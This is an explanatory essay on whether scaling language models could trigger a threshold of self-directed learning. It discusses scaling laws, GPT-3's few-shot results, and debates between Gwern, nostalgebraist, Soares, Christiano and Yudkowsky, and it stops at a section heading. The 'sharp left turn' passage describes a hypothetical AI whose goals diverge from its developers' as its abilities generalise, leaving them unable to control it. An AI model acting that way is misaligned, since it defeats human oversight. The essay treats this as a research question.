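# Will scaling language models past a threshold make them acquire new capabilities on their own?

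## What is being claimed, and what would count as the change?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence expect language models to pass a threshold. They think engineers now add abilities gradually, by making models larger and training them on more data, but that at some scale a model will match people on enough tasks to learn the rest by itself. People usually compare this to water freezing, where a little more cooling turns a liquid into a solid.

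This is a folk hypothesis, with no founding paper or agreed wording. It circulates in essays, interviews and forum threads, and two people who accept it may have different events in mind. Anyone who wants to test it has to state it precisely first, which takes some background.

### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Most then train the model further to follow instructions. Many also use reinforcement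 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely.

Loss is the average error of the model's predictions, and lower is better. To compute it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token, then average over the text. A probability of one half gives a value of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Loss does not directly measure how well the model translates, does arithmetic or performs any other task.

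Scaling means increasing the parameters, the data and the computation that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what this does to loss. They trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along a strikingly regular curve. For a model with N parameters and ample data, they fitted

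L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law, and this one is a power law. The constant N_c depends on how the text is cut into tokens, so the exponent is more informative. Doubling the parameters reliably multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss through parameters alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many. The exponent for optimally allocated computation is smaller, 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

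Loss cannot keep falling to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Later researchers therefore added a constant: L(X) = ε + (X₀/X)^α, where X is whichever quantity they are scaling. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains ε as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that their own formulas contradict each other at a large enough scale, where the loss predicted from computation drops below what the slowly growing training data could support. The laws must fail at or before that point, which they estimated at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is also no settled account of why loss follows a power law.

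The threshold hypothesis draws initial support from a warning in the same 2020 paper. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as a smooth curve of economic growth doesn't show which technologies produced it.

### What a phase change is

Physicists describe a phase change with a control quantity, an order parameter and a critical point. The control quantity is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter measures how organised the material is, and is typically zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The critical point is the value of the control quantity at which the phase changes. Iron, for example, has no net magnetisation when hot, but below a certain temperature its atoms begin to line up and magnetisation appears.

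Iron's magnetization grows continuously from zero as the iron cools, whereas water's density changes abruptly when it freezes. Both are phase changes, so even in physics the term does not always imply an abrupt change.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found that this vocabulary fits language models poorly. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" reduces a huge body of interdependent text, a huge set of interdependent parameters, or both to one axis of a graph. A jump in a test score also does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised. Adding a missing final loop can make a failing computer program work, but that edit is not comparable to freezing.

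That objection weakens the analogy more than the expectation behind it, since a person could give up all talk of phases and still believe in the threshold. But the physics is useful for asking what the order parameter would be, meaning the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. The natural candidate is the share of unfamiliar tasks that a system can learn to do at human level with no human help. Most tests of language models instead measure what the system can already do.

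### The chain of claims

Written out, the expectation rests on four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers scale up their models.
2. As loss falls, the models reach human level on more and more kinds of task.
3. Once a system covers enough tasks, it can learn the ones it still lacks.
4. It does this learning without human direction.

The closest thing to a written version of the claim is the "enthusiast's argument" in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who reconstructed the argument in order to dispute it. The argument is that falling loss leads to general intelligence, and it has no separate step about models learning on their own.

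That step should be treated separately from the claim that a system covers a wide range of tasks. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, reports on an article in *Nature* by four scholars who argue that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived. They define general intelligence by breadth and depth of ability, without requiring perfection or universality. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the systems can teach themselves anything.

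Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator holds many efficient procedures for arithmetic but cannot adapt any of them into a new one. A gifted mathematician, they argue, is more than a large collection of calculators. If language models resemble such a collection, adding tasks to those they can do brings them no closer to learning the next one, though it might if the tasks share parts that a model can recombine. Loss could fall in either case, so a falling loss curve alone is not evidence that a model which covers more tasks is better able to learn new ones.

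In its last claim, the hypothesis also predicts self-directed capability acquisition, which means the system finds out what it cannot do, chooses to learn it, learns it and keeps it. A model that quickly learned whatever people chose to teach it would be extremely useful, but it would not meet this standard because it would still depend on its teachers.

### Where the change would happen

People who accept all four claims can still disagree about where the change happens, and they often treat evidence for one location as evidence for another.

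Some place the change inside the model, as a result of pretraining alone. On this view, a network trained to predict enough text acquires a general method of learning in addition to its particular skills. But developers train a model and then freeze its weights, as the newsletter Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A frozen model can't store new learning in its weights. It can still do in-context learning, which means using examples or experience in its current input, but what it gains that way disappears with the input. So pretraining could perhaps produce a quick learner, but a system whose abilities accumulate would need some further mechanism.

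Others mean a model together with a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Here the threshold is the point at which the combination can complete a learning loop, in which it notices a gap, chooses a goal, gets practice, checks the results and stores what it learned. This threshold might be sharp because the chance of error accumulates over many steps. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, a writer called janus considered a task of 100 steps in which any single error is fatal. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about three times in 100,000. At 99% per step it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. Steady improvement on individual steps thus produces an abrupt change in how often the whole task is completed, with no reorganisation inside the network. The calculation is a simplification,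 as janus said, and the success rate would rise more gradually for a system that could catch and repair its own errors.

The essay *Will Scaling Work?* describes how such a loop might sustain itself. A model that completes a coding task once in 100 attempts trains on its successes, improves to 10 and then 90 in 100, moves on to longer tasks, and begins to critique its own failures. This requires a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge, to determine whether each attempt succeeded. The essay argues that the model's judgement of its own reasoning need not be perfect. *So far, bigger and bigger language models*, from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, was much more doubtful. It accepted that the method may be valuable for writing code, but expected domains with large gains of this sort to be the exception, and gave translation as an example of a task where nobody should expect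 indefinite self-improvement. The two disagree mainly about how many tasks have a usable verifier.

The remaining possibility is that the change happens in the development process, when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This is called recursive self-improvement if each version is also better at making the next. Development could speed up several times over in this way without any individual model learning anything on its own, and people might still pick every goal and run every training job. Faster research and self-directed learning, such as a model teaching itself chess, are therefore weak evidence for each other.

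### Sudden, fast, unpredicted, qualitative

Writers use these four words almost interchangeably for the expected change, though they are answers to different questions.

A change is sudden if it happens over a narrow range of the quantity being varied. Jacob Steinhardt gives the example of uranium in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). A small amount does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough sustains a nuclear reaction. Physicists can calculate the necessary amount beforehand, so a sudden change can be predictable.

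"Fast" refers to calendar time, so progress can be fast and still follow a smooth curve. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was 117 times the size of GPT-2 from the year before, as the essayist Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and its loss was still about what the existing curve predicted.

A change can be gradual and still be unpredicted, because whether it was predicted depends on the forecasters. GPT-3 could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its input. Steinhardt called this an unexpected ability that had appeared without anyone training for it. nostalgebraist judged that the same ability had grown with model size as gradually as everything else.

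A qualitative change is a change in kind, and it can happen gradually. Steinhardt's example is specialisation, the division of labour that larger populations make possible. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for only the sharp ones. In an earlier essay, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he observed that emergent behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold.

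Much of the technical literature defines emergence less carefully. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls abilities emergent when nobody could have predicted their improvement by extrapolating a scaling law, and equates this with a sudden change. This conflates whether an improvement could be forecast with the shape of the performance curve. Below, an emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict.

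The threshold hypothesis requires a qualitative change, and the comparison with freezing water adds that the change is sudden. If models gradually became able to direct their own learning over several years, the comparison would be wrong, but most of the practical consequences would still follow.

### Could the hypothesis turn out to be false?

Two philosophers, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), took up this question in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They split the belief in scaling into two. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on text held back from training falls as a power law of the computation spent. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as that error falls. (Gwern uses the same labels differently. For Gwern, the strong hypothesis is that simply enlarging a suitable network will bring out ever more sophisticated behaviour, and the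 weak one is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale each piece.)

The weak hypothesis would be false if developers used more computation and the error stopped falling. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still find it uninteresting, because a lower error matters to people only if it brings abilities. An idea they call the compression hypothesis is supposed to supply that link. According to this hypothesis, a model cannot predict unseen text well by memorising. It must build compact summaries of whatever produced the text, which may amount to a simulation of part of the world. They cite some supporting evidence, such as a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that built an internal picture of the board, but consider the general claim unproven.

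Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong hypothesis cannot be proved wrong in its present form, because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any new ability as confirmation and, if none appears, say the model was too small. They even treat unpredictability as a mark of genuine emergence, which rules out forecasts that could prove them wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers could recognise the abilities if they appeared. Intelligence tests work for people because scores on many different tasks rise and fall together, and they report that language models' results on such tests lack the corresponding pattern. If so, a model's score of 150 means very little, and "human level" in the chain of claims is harder to define than it sounds.

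The argument is sound against the version it addresses, and it applies fully to the threshold hypothesis. The claim that "at some coverage of tasks, the system can learn the rest" sets no upper limit on coverage, so one clear case would establish it, but no number of models that fall short could refute it. This is a fault in the wording and can be fixed. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend that researchers name the abilities in advance, register predictions before testing, and score results with more than one kind of metric.

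### Four tests

To be usable, the hypothesis has to specify what we would observe if the change had happened. Four properties would distinguish the change from an ordinary improvement.

The change must be general, meaning that the system acquires new capabilities across unrelated domains, including some for which its developers prepared no training tasks. An improvement in mathematics alone, however large, would not count because it is a gain in one skill.

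Learning is self-directed to the extent that the system, rather than people, does the work at each stage of the learning loop. If engineers spotted the weakness, chose the goal, built the practice problems and wrote the verifier, the system did only the practising. It is easy to overlook who did the work because published results tend to describe the model's performance more fully than the staff's labour.

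Retention requires that the system can still do the new task next week, in a fresh session, without the original lesson in its input. In-context learning alone does not meet this requirement. A scaffold that saves notes or working code and reliably uses them later could meet it, though this would support the scaffold reading rather than a change within the model.

Compounding means that each gain makes the next one easier. Suppose the first new skill takes an amount c of compute to learn, and each later skill takes r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.9, the total is at most c/(1 − r), so the system could learn any number of remaining skills with no more than ten times the compute it used for the first. If r is 1, every skill takes the same amount of compute. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth skill takes more than a hundred times as much as the first, and even a system that learns entirely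 by itself would slow to a halt. The scaling laws for loss describe diminishing returns, in which each further halving of the loss multiplies the compute needed by the same enormous factor. For a system to learn the remaining tasks quickly after passing the threshold, its learning would have to avoid these diminishing returns.

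## Why did GPT-3 lead people to expect such a change?

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, made the threshold seem plausible to many people who had not taken the idea seriously. They were most impressed by its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that he changed his expectations sharply in this period and then took a two-year position at OpenAI. The blogger phylliidadev went further, forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) within three years, partly because GPT-3 seemed close to human performance in using language, and looked back on that forecast in *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023).

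### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of solved examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to skip this step. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens of text and did not change its weights after that. They then gave it each task as text in its input (the prompt), with no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

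OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2, which answered only 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.6% with no examples, 23.0% with one and 29.9% in the few-shot condition. A fine-tuned model still did better, at 36.6%. But on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3's few-shot score of 71.2% beat every fine-tuned system in the comparison.

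A few dozen examples in a prompt can't teach a model the answers to trivia questions, so GPT-3 must have absorbed those facts in pretraining. To test whether it could learn from examples in the prompt, Brown and colleagues invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered it 8% of the time with no examples, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. It almost never recovered a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

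Arithmetic improved more abruptly with size. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating answers rather than repeating memorized ones.

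The trend across model sizes mattered most for the threshold hypothesis. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did, and Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at learning from their input. Anyone who extended that trend far enough could imagine a model that would learn almost any task from its input.

GPT-3 was far from acquiring new capabilities on its own. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. People also chose every task and wrote every example, and the model kept nothing it learned from them once the input changed. Of the four properties in the tests above, GPT-3 showed some evidence of generality and none of self-direction, retention or compounding.

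### Gwern's argument from prediction

Gwern's essay on GPT-3 gave a reason to expect the trend to continue. It starts from the order in which a network learns. An untrained model that guesses text one character at a time has a loss of 8 bits per character (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). Learning how often each letter occurs reduces the loss to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words reduces it to a little under 3. The model's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. Gwern offered these numbers as illustrations, based on watching small networks train.

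After that, further improvements lower the loss only slightly. Always choosing the correct pronoun, such as "she" for someone called Janelle, lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with picking "he" or "she" at random. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by correctly predicting the rare passages that depend on causes, logic or people's motives. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that reached it would have to understand whatever people understand.

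Gwern argued that a network would not go on memorising text indefinitely, because this would eventually take up too much room. In the space needed for a general method of addition, a network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums, so it memorises sums early in training. But no network can store all the arithmetic on the internet. With enough data, the general method becomes the more compact way to predict the text, and Gwern suggested that the switch to it might be a phase transition.

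The last step applies the same reasoning to learning. Internet text contains a huge number of small, slightly different tasks. Storing a separate method for each would again take too much room, so training favours a general procedure that works out from the context what the current task is and how to do it. Gwern thought GPT-2 had been too small, or had trained too briefly, to find this procedure, and that GPT-3 had found it. On this view, more scale would bring out more sophisticated behaviour, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

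Gwern had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3. Many algorithms can solve any problem in principle but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or a model might have used all its capacity storing facts. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the necessary scale was within reach, so the case depended heavily on how much better GPT-3 really was.

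### Had the loss halved?

In an essay, Gwern tried to quantify the improvement, giving a loss of 3.32 for GPT-2, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a future model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation. On these figures, GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss, and Gwern asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring.

The halving is a mistake that comes from mixing units. Gwern worked out GPT-2's loss from its perplexity, which was about 10. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain, and the loss is its logarithm. Gwern took the logarithm to base 2, so 3.32 is in bits. The other two figures come from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted,

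L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of them. Losses on this curve appear to be in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

GPT-2's perplexity can be used to check whether the losses are in nats or bits. The curve extends the work of Kaplan and colleagues, whose law for parameters predicts a loss of (8.8 × 10^13 / 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 = 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size. In nats, that loss means a perplexity of about 10, which is roughly what GPT-2 had. In bits, it would mean a perplexity of about 5.

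| | Gwern's figure | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.32 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's computation | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

Measured in the same units, the loss fell by about 25% between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Perplexity is the quantity that nearly halved, falling by 43%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained the two models on different collections of text. But both models have a score on the Penn Treebank, an older collection, where perplexity also fell by 43%, from 35.8 to 20.5.

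Correcting the error helps Gwern's broader case. The projected drop from 1.73 to 1.24 is 28% in either unit, since both numbers come from the same formula. That would be a slightly larger step, in proportion, than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though Gwern thought it would be smaller. And if GPT-3's new abilities came with a 25% reduction rather than a 50% one, each further reduction looks more valuable.

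The projection is uncertain. Its formula leaves out the irreducible loss, which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, had to include to describe models of images, video and mathematics. More computation can reduce only the loss above this minimum, so 1,000 times the computation would probably reduce the total loss by less than 28%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats scaling laws as local fits, which may not hold outside the range that researchers have measured.

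The comparison with people is weaker still. Gwern guessed from a patchy set of benchmarks that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a human, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much computation. But Brown and colleagues put the average token at about 0.7 words, which is roughly four characters. GPT-3's 2.50 bits per token is then about 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than the 0.7 that Gwern had given for people. These figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-3 was already predicting text about as well as people do on average.

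Yet Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Gwern had used almost the same example, ice cream in a freezer, to illustrate the kind of error that human-level prediction would rule out. By Gwern's own account, though, such errors add so little to the average loss that a model can make up for them by being better than people at recalling names, phrases and facts. We therefore can't tell from a model's average loss whether it can reason.

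### nostalgebraist's reply

nostalgebraist wrote the fullest reply in July 2021 and published it, unfinished, that November. It breaks the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more computation and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss could well keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. It would have to continue a textbook on advanced mathematics, for example, or invent the new arguments that a leading economist would make in a debate.
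4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last claim. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computation, the scaling laws are important. If it takes 10^100 times, they are irrelevant in practice. The abilities that matter might also lie in a final sliver of loss too small to measure. According to nostalgebraist, the enthusiasts' only real evidence on this point was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, so most of the essay questions whether it was.

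nostalgebraist observed that a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks where Brown and colleagues compared them. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, BERT-Large averaged 69.0 and GPT-3 averaged 71.8. nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-3 was much more capable than its few-shot scores showed, or the extra size had added very little. Prompting could not settle which, because a language model learns to continue text plausibly, which does not always require doing a task as well as it can, whereas fine-tuning trains it to do the task well.

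GPT-3 and BERT-Large nearly tied on SuperGLUE, but BERT-Large trained on 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 per task. nostalgebraist pointed out that some fine-tuned models in the comparison had only a few hundred examples for a task, and that BERT can manage with 10 to 100 if someone tries hard enough. But engineers have to supply that effort, and the threshold hypothesis is about how much of this preparation a model can do without. GPT-3 needed much less of it.

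nostalgebraist also doubted that the examples in a prompt teach the model anything. No one can learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, so a model that translates better after reading them must have known French already. janus had looked at GPT-3's failures in translating French without examples and found that the model often hadn't attempted the task at all. It might output a blank line or repeat the French. The examples seemed to help by making clear that the user wanted a translation, and a well-worded instruction could do the same job.

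In a comment on the essay, janus described a similar result for sorting lists of five whole numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task and 50% with ten examples. It succeeded 76% of the time when the request had no examples but was laid out like documentation for the programming language Python. The best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the model must already have had the ability.

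This explains much of the benefit from examples, but probably not all of it. Removing punctuation from inside words is an artificial task that GPT-3 had probably never seen, yet its score rose from 8% to 67% with examples. Brown and colleagues had said that few-shot results range from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one, and that they could not tell where each task fell. janus also still believed that GPT-3 could learn from its input to some degree. So GPT-3 was some evidence for a general learning procedure, but weaker evidence than the phrase "few-shot learners" suggests.

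The third test was about American presidents. An OpenAI chart had suggested that models gain knowledge in stages. When asked for the first and the second president, models with about 100 million parameters favoured George Washington both times, and only models with around 3 billion parameters got both right. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models of several sizes a list of presidents with their dates in office, and checked how highly each model ranked the correct start of the next name. Small models often ranked it in their top ten even when it was not their first choice, and the ranking improved gradually with size.

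That result is good evidence that a model can have knowledge before it can use that knowledge to answer a question. It doesn't directly test OpenAI's claim, because continuing a list in order is easier than working out what "second president" means. nostalgebraist expected the result to depend on the prompt and never finished that part of the essay.

In November 2021 nostalgebraist corrected the essay's claim that nobody knew how GPT models would perform if researchers tested them as thoroughly as BERT. A paper from that March had introduced P-tuning, a method that trains a small addition to the model's input in place of a worded prompt. P-tuning had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. nostalgebraist knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3, so it remained unclear how much GPT-3's size had added.

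### The two forecasts in December 2026

nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text and produce more writing that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would come of the reasoning. That forecast has failed. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and proof checkers have confirmed some of the proofs step by step. Text that merely sounded like reasoning would not pass such a check.

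A second forecast has held up little better. Shortly before GPT-4 came out in 2023, nostalgebraist predicted in *gpt-4 prediction* that for at least a year businesses would use it much as they used GPT-3, mainly for marketing copy and some help with coding. Nostalgebraist's reason was that nobody knew how to put such models to work. A model doing everything expected of a junior software developer was one example given of evidence against the prediction. Whether or not the prediction held for that first year, models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

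nostalgebraist was more perceptive about what GPT-3 lacked. Replying to janus, nostalgebraist described human reasoning as a babbler that proposes ideas and a critic that rejects most of them. GPT-3 had only the babbler. Each token it produced became a fixed part of its input, so by the time a bad argument was recognisable as bad, the model was already committed to it. nostalgebraist suspected that a language model would work better as one part of a larger algorithm. Brown and colleagues had likewise expected pure text prediction to reach its limits, and had named reinforcement learning as one possible addition. Developers did later add it, so the systems that proved the forecast wrong were not simply larger versions of GPT-3.

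For the same reason, the outcome supports Gwern's conclusion more than the argument for it. Gwern expected further scaling to bring large gains in reasoning, and the gains came, but they do not show that lower loss on text would have been enough to produce them. The forecast was also vague at first. In the 2020 essay, Gwern asked what larger models would learn and answered, "I don't know." Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggested more specifically that automated theorem proving might be close to a phase transition, and theorem proving did then improve rapidly.

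In the same review, Gwern predicted that continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring new skills without losing old ones, would "just happen" once developers trained models continuously on incoming data. In a note added in 2025, Gwern said that research still supported this but that nobody was using it in practice. Five years after GPT-3, then, scaling had made models much better at reasoning but had not yet given deployed models the retention that the threshold hypothesis requires.

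Whether abilities grow smoothly is a separate question from whether they grow large. nostalgebraist argued that training rewards a model most for improving where it is worst, so each skill improves gradually, working 10% of the time, then 11%, and so on. The original essay allowed one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic, and the corrections added early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. By the time of the GPT-4 forecast, nostalgebraist accepted that some abilities stay at zero and then appear suddenly. janus's calculation for a 100-step task shows one way this can happen.

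None of this depends on whether the forecast about reasoning was right. nostalgebraist had run a chatbot on three successively larger models and barely noticed any single change, though the difference between the smallest and the largest was clear. Many small improvements in reasoning could add up to a system that proves new theorems, without a sudden jump in ability at any point. nostalgebraist may have been right that most steps were small, but was wrong to expect them to add up to so little.

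## Does the difference between apes and humans show that such a threshold exists?

Human evolution is the best-known example of small improvements adding up to a large difference. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and is organized in much the same way. Yet humans have developed science and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Many people who expect a threshold take this as proof that a learning system has already crossed one. If a somewhat larger brain could learn almost anything instead of a few useful habits, perhaps a somewhat larger language model could too.

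### A bigger brain or a better one?

The simplest version of the argument is about size alone. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has counted the neurons in the brains of many species, found about 86 billion in the human brain, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. She therefore describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. Gwern relied on the same comparison. Brain volume also correlates with general cognitive ability among other primates. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) used this correlation in living species to estimate the abilities of extinct ones.

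That correlation doesn't show that there is a threshold, because ability could rise steadily with size. If a model's parameters are the counterpart of brain size, language models have already grown much more than our ancestors' brains did. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 alone was larger than three successive fourfold increases, and GPT-3 still could not teach itself new skills. So a fourfold increase could, at most, make the difference for a system that was already near the threshold or already organised in the right way.

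Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks that humans differ from apes mostly in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information, rather than in its size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

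Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. He reasons that if a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use or extra neurons added little to thinking, evolution would keep the saving and brains would shrink.

He also argues that progress in intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware, since humans evolved from *Australopithecus* with about a fourfold increase in brain size. This is a useful check on pessimism about the large increases in compute needed for progress under the scaling laws. But those laws describe what happens when developers enlarge a model without changing the method, and evolution improved the method too.

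Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the comparison with apes, allows that extra computing power alone might push some future AI design over a threshold, but he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. The value of more hardware changes whenever the algorithms improve, so in his view "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". He therefore rejects the version of the comparison from which we could calculate how large a model has to be.

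### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the argument a form closer to the threshold hypothesis. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI system will at some point start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects that the system will probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats, because humans reached the Moon even though natural selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering.

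Soares expects the gains to arrive together because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A system that has learned enough of those lessons can apply them almost anywhere. As evidence that such a change can be abrupt, he cites how humans with machines suddenly outperformed every other animal on measures like airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He worries mainly that the system's goals will not generalise along with its abilities, so that developers lose control of it.

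Soares's sharp left turn is a claim about how widely a system can apply and extend what it has learned, not about recursive self-improvement. Humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, and he expects that an AI system could make a similar jump.

Soares mentions the usual objections but chooses not to argue against them in that essay. He also admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not name the levels, so we can't judge from AI's recent success in proving long-standing conjectures whether he was wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same weakness in the strong scaling hypothesis.

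### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply was *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution hardly selected for either. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help a species much later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a very long time.

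On this account, evolution gradually improves whatever it selects for, while other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness, so if a crude general learner would be useful, they will build one as soon as they can and then improve it. Weak versions will therefore appear well before strong ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed the essay online. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general, and that we can learn something about intelligence from the human case whatever evolution was selecting for. He argued that evolution adds a few genes at a time, yet humans gained many new abilities at once. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up many fields together, and that AI developers might come across something similar.

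Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality, and he found it very plausible that the first general AI systems would be weaker than humans. He denied only that this would give the world years to get used to them. Christiano had written that developers could probably already build systems that would eventually learn everything on their own, and he thought nobody did so because the systems would be extremely slow. In his reply, he therefore argued only against a sudden change and left open the possibility that AI systems will come to direct their own learning.

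It is also less reassuring for language models than for most technologies. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, put the chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement at only 30%. Researchers can overlook such improvements for years, as they did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the skills they want, so they may train a system on something easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, as Ngo says happened with GPT-3.

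In that example, Christiano's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples was a by-product of learning to predict text. If traits that nobody is selecting for can change quickly, abilities that come out of pretraining could too. The argument for gradual progress is stronger for skills that developers target with reinforcement learning, because they measure and reward something closer to the skill they want.

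### How much did culture do?

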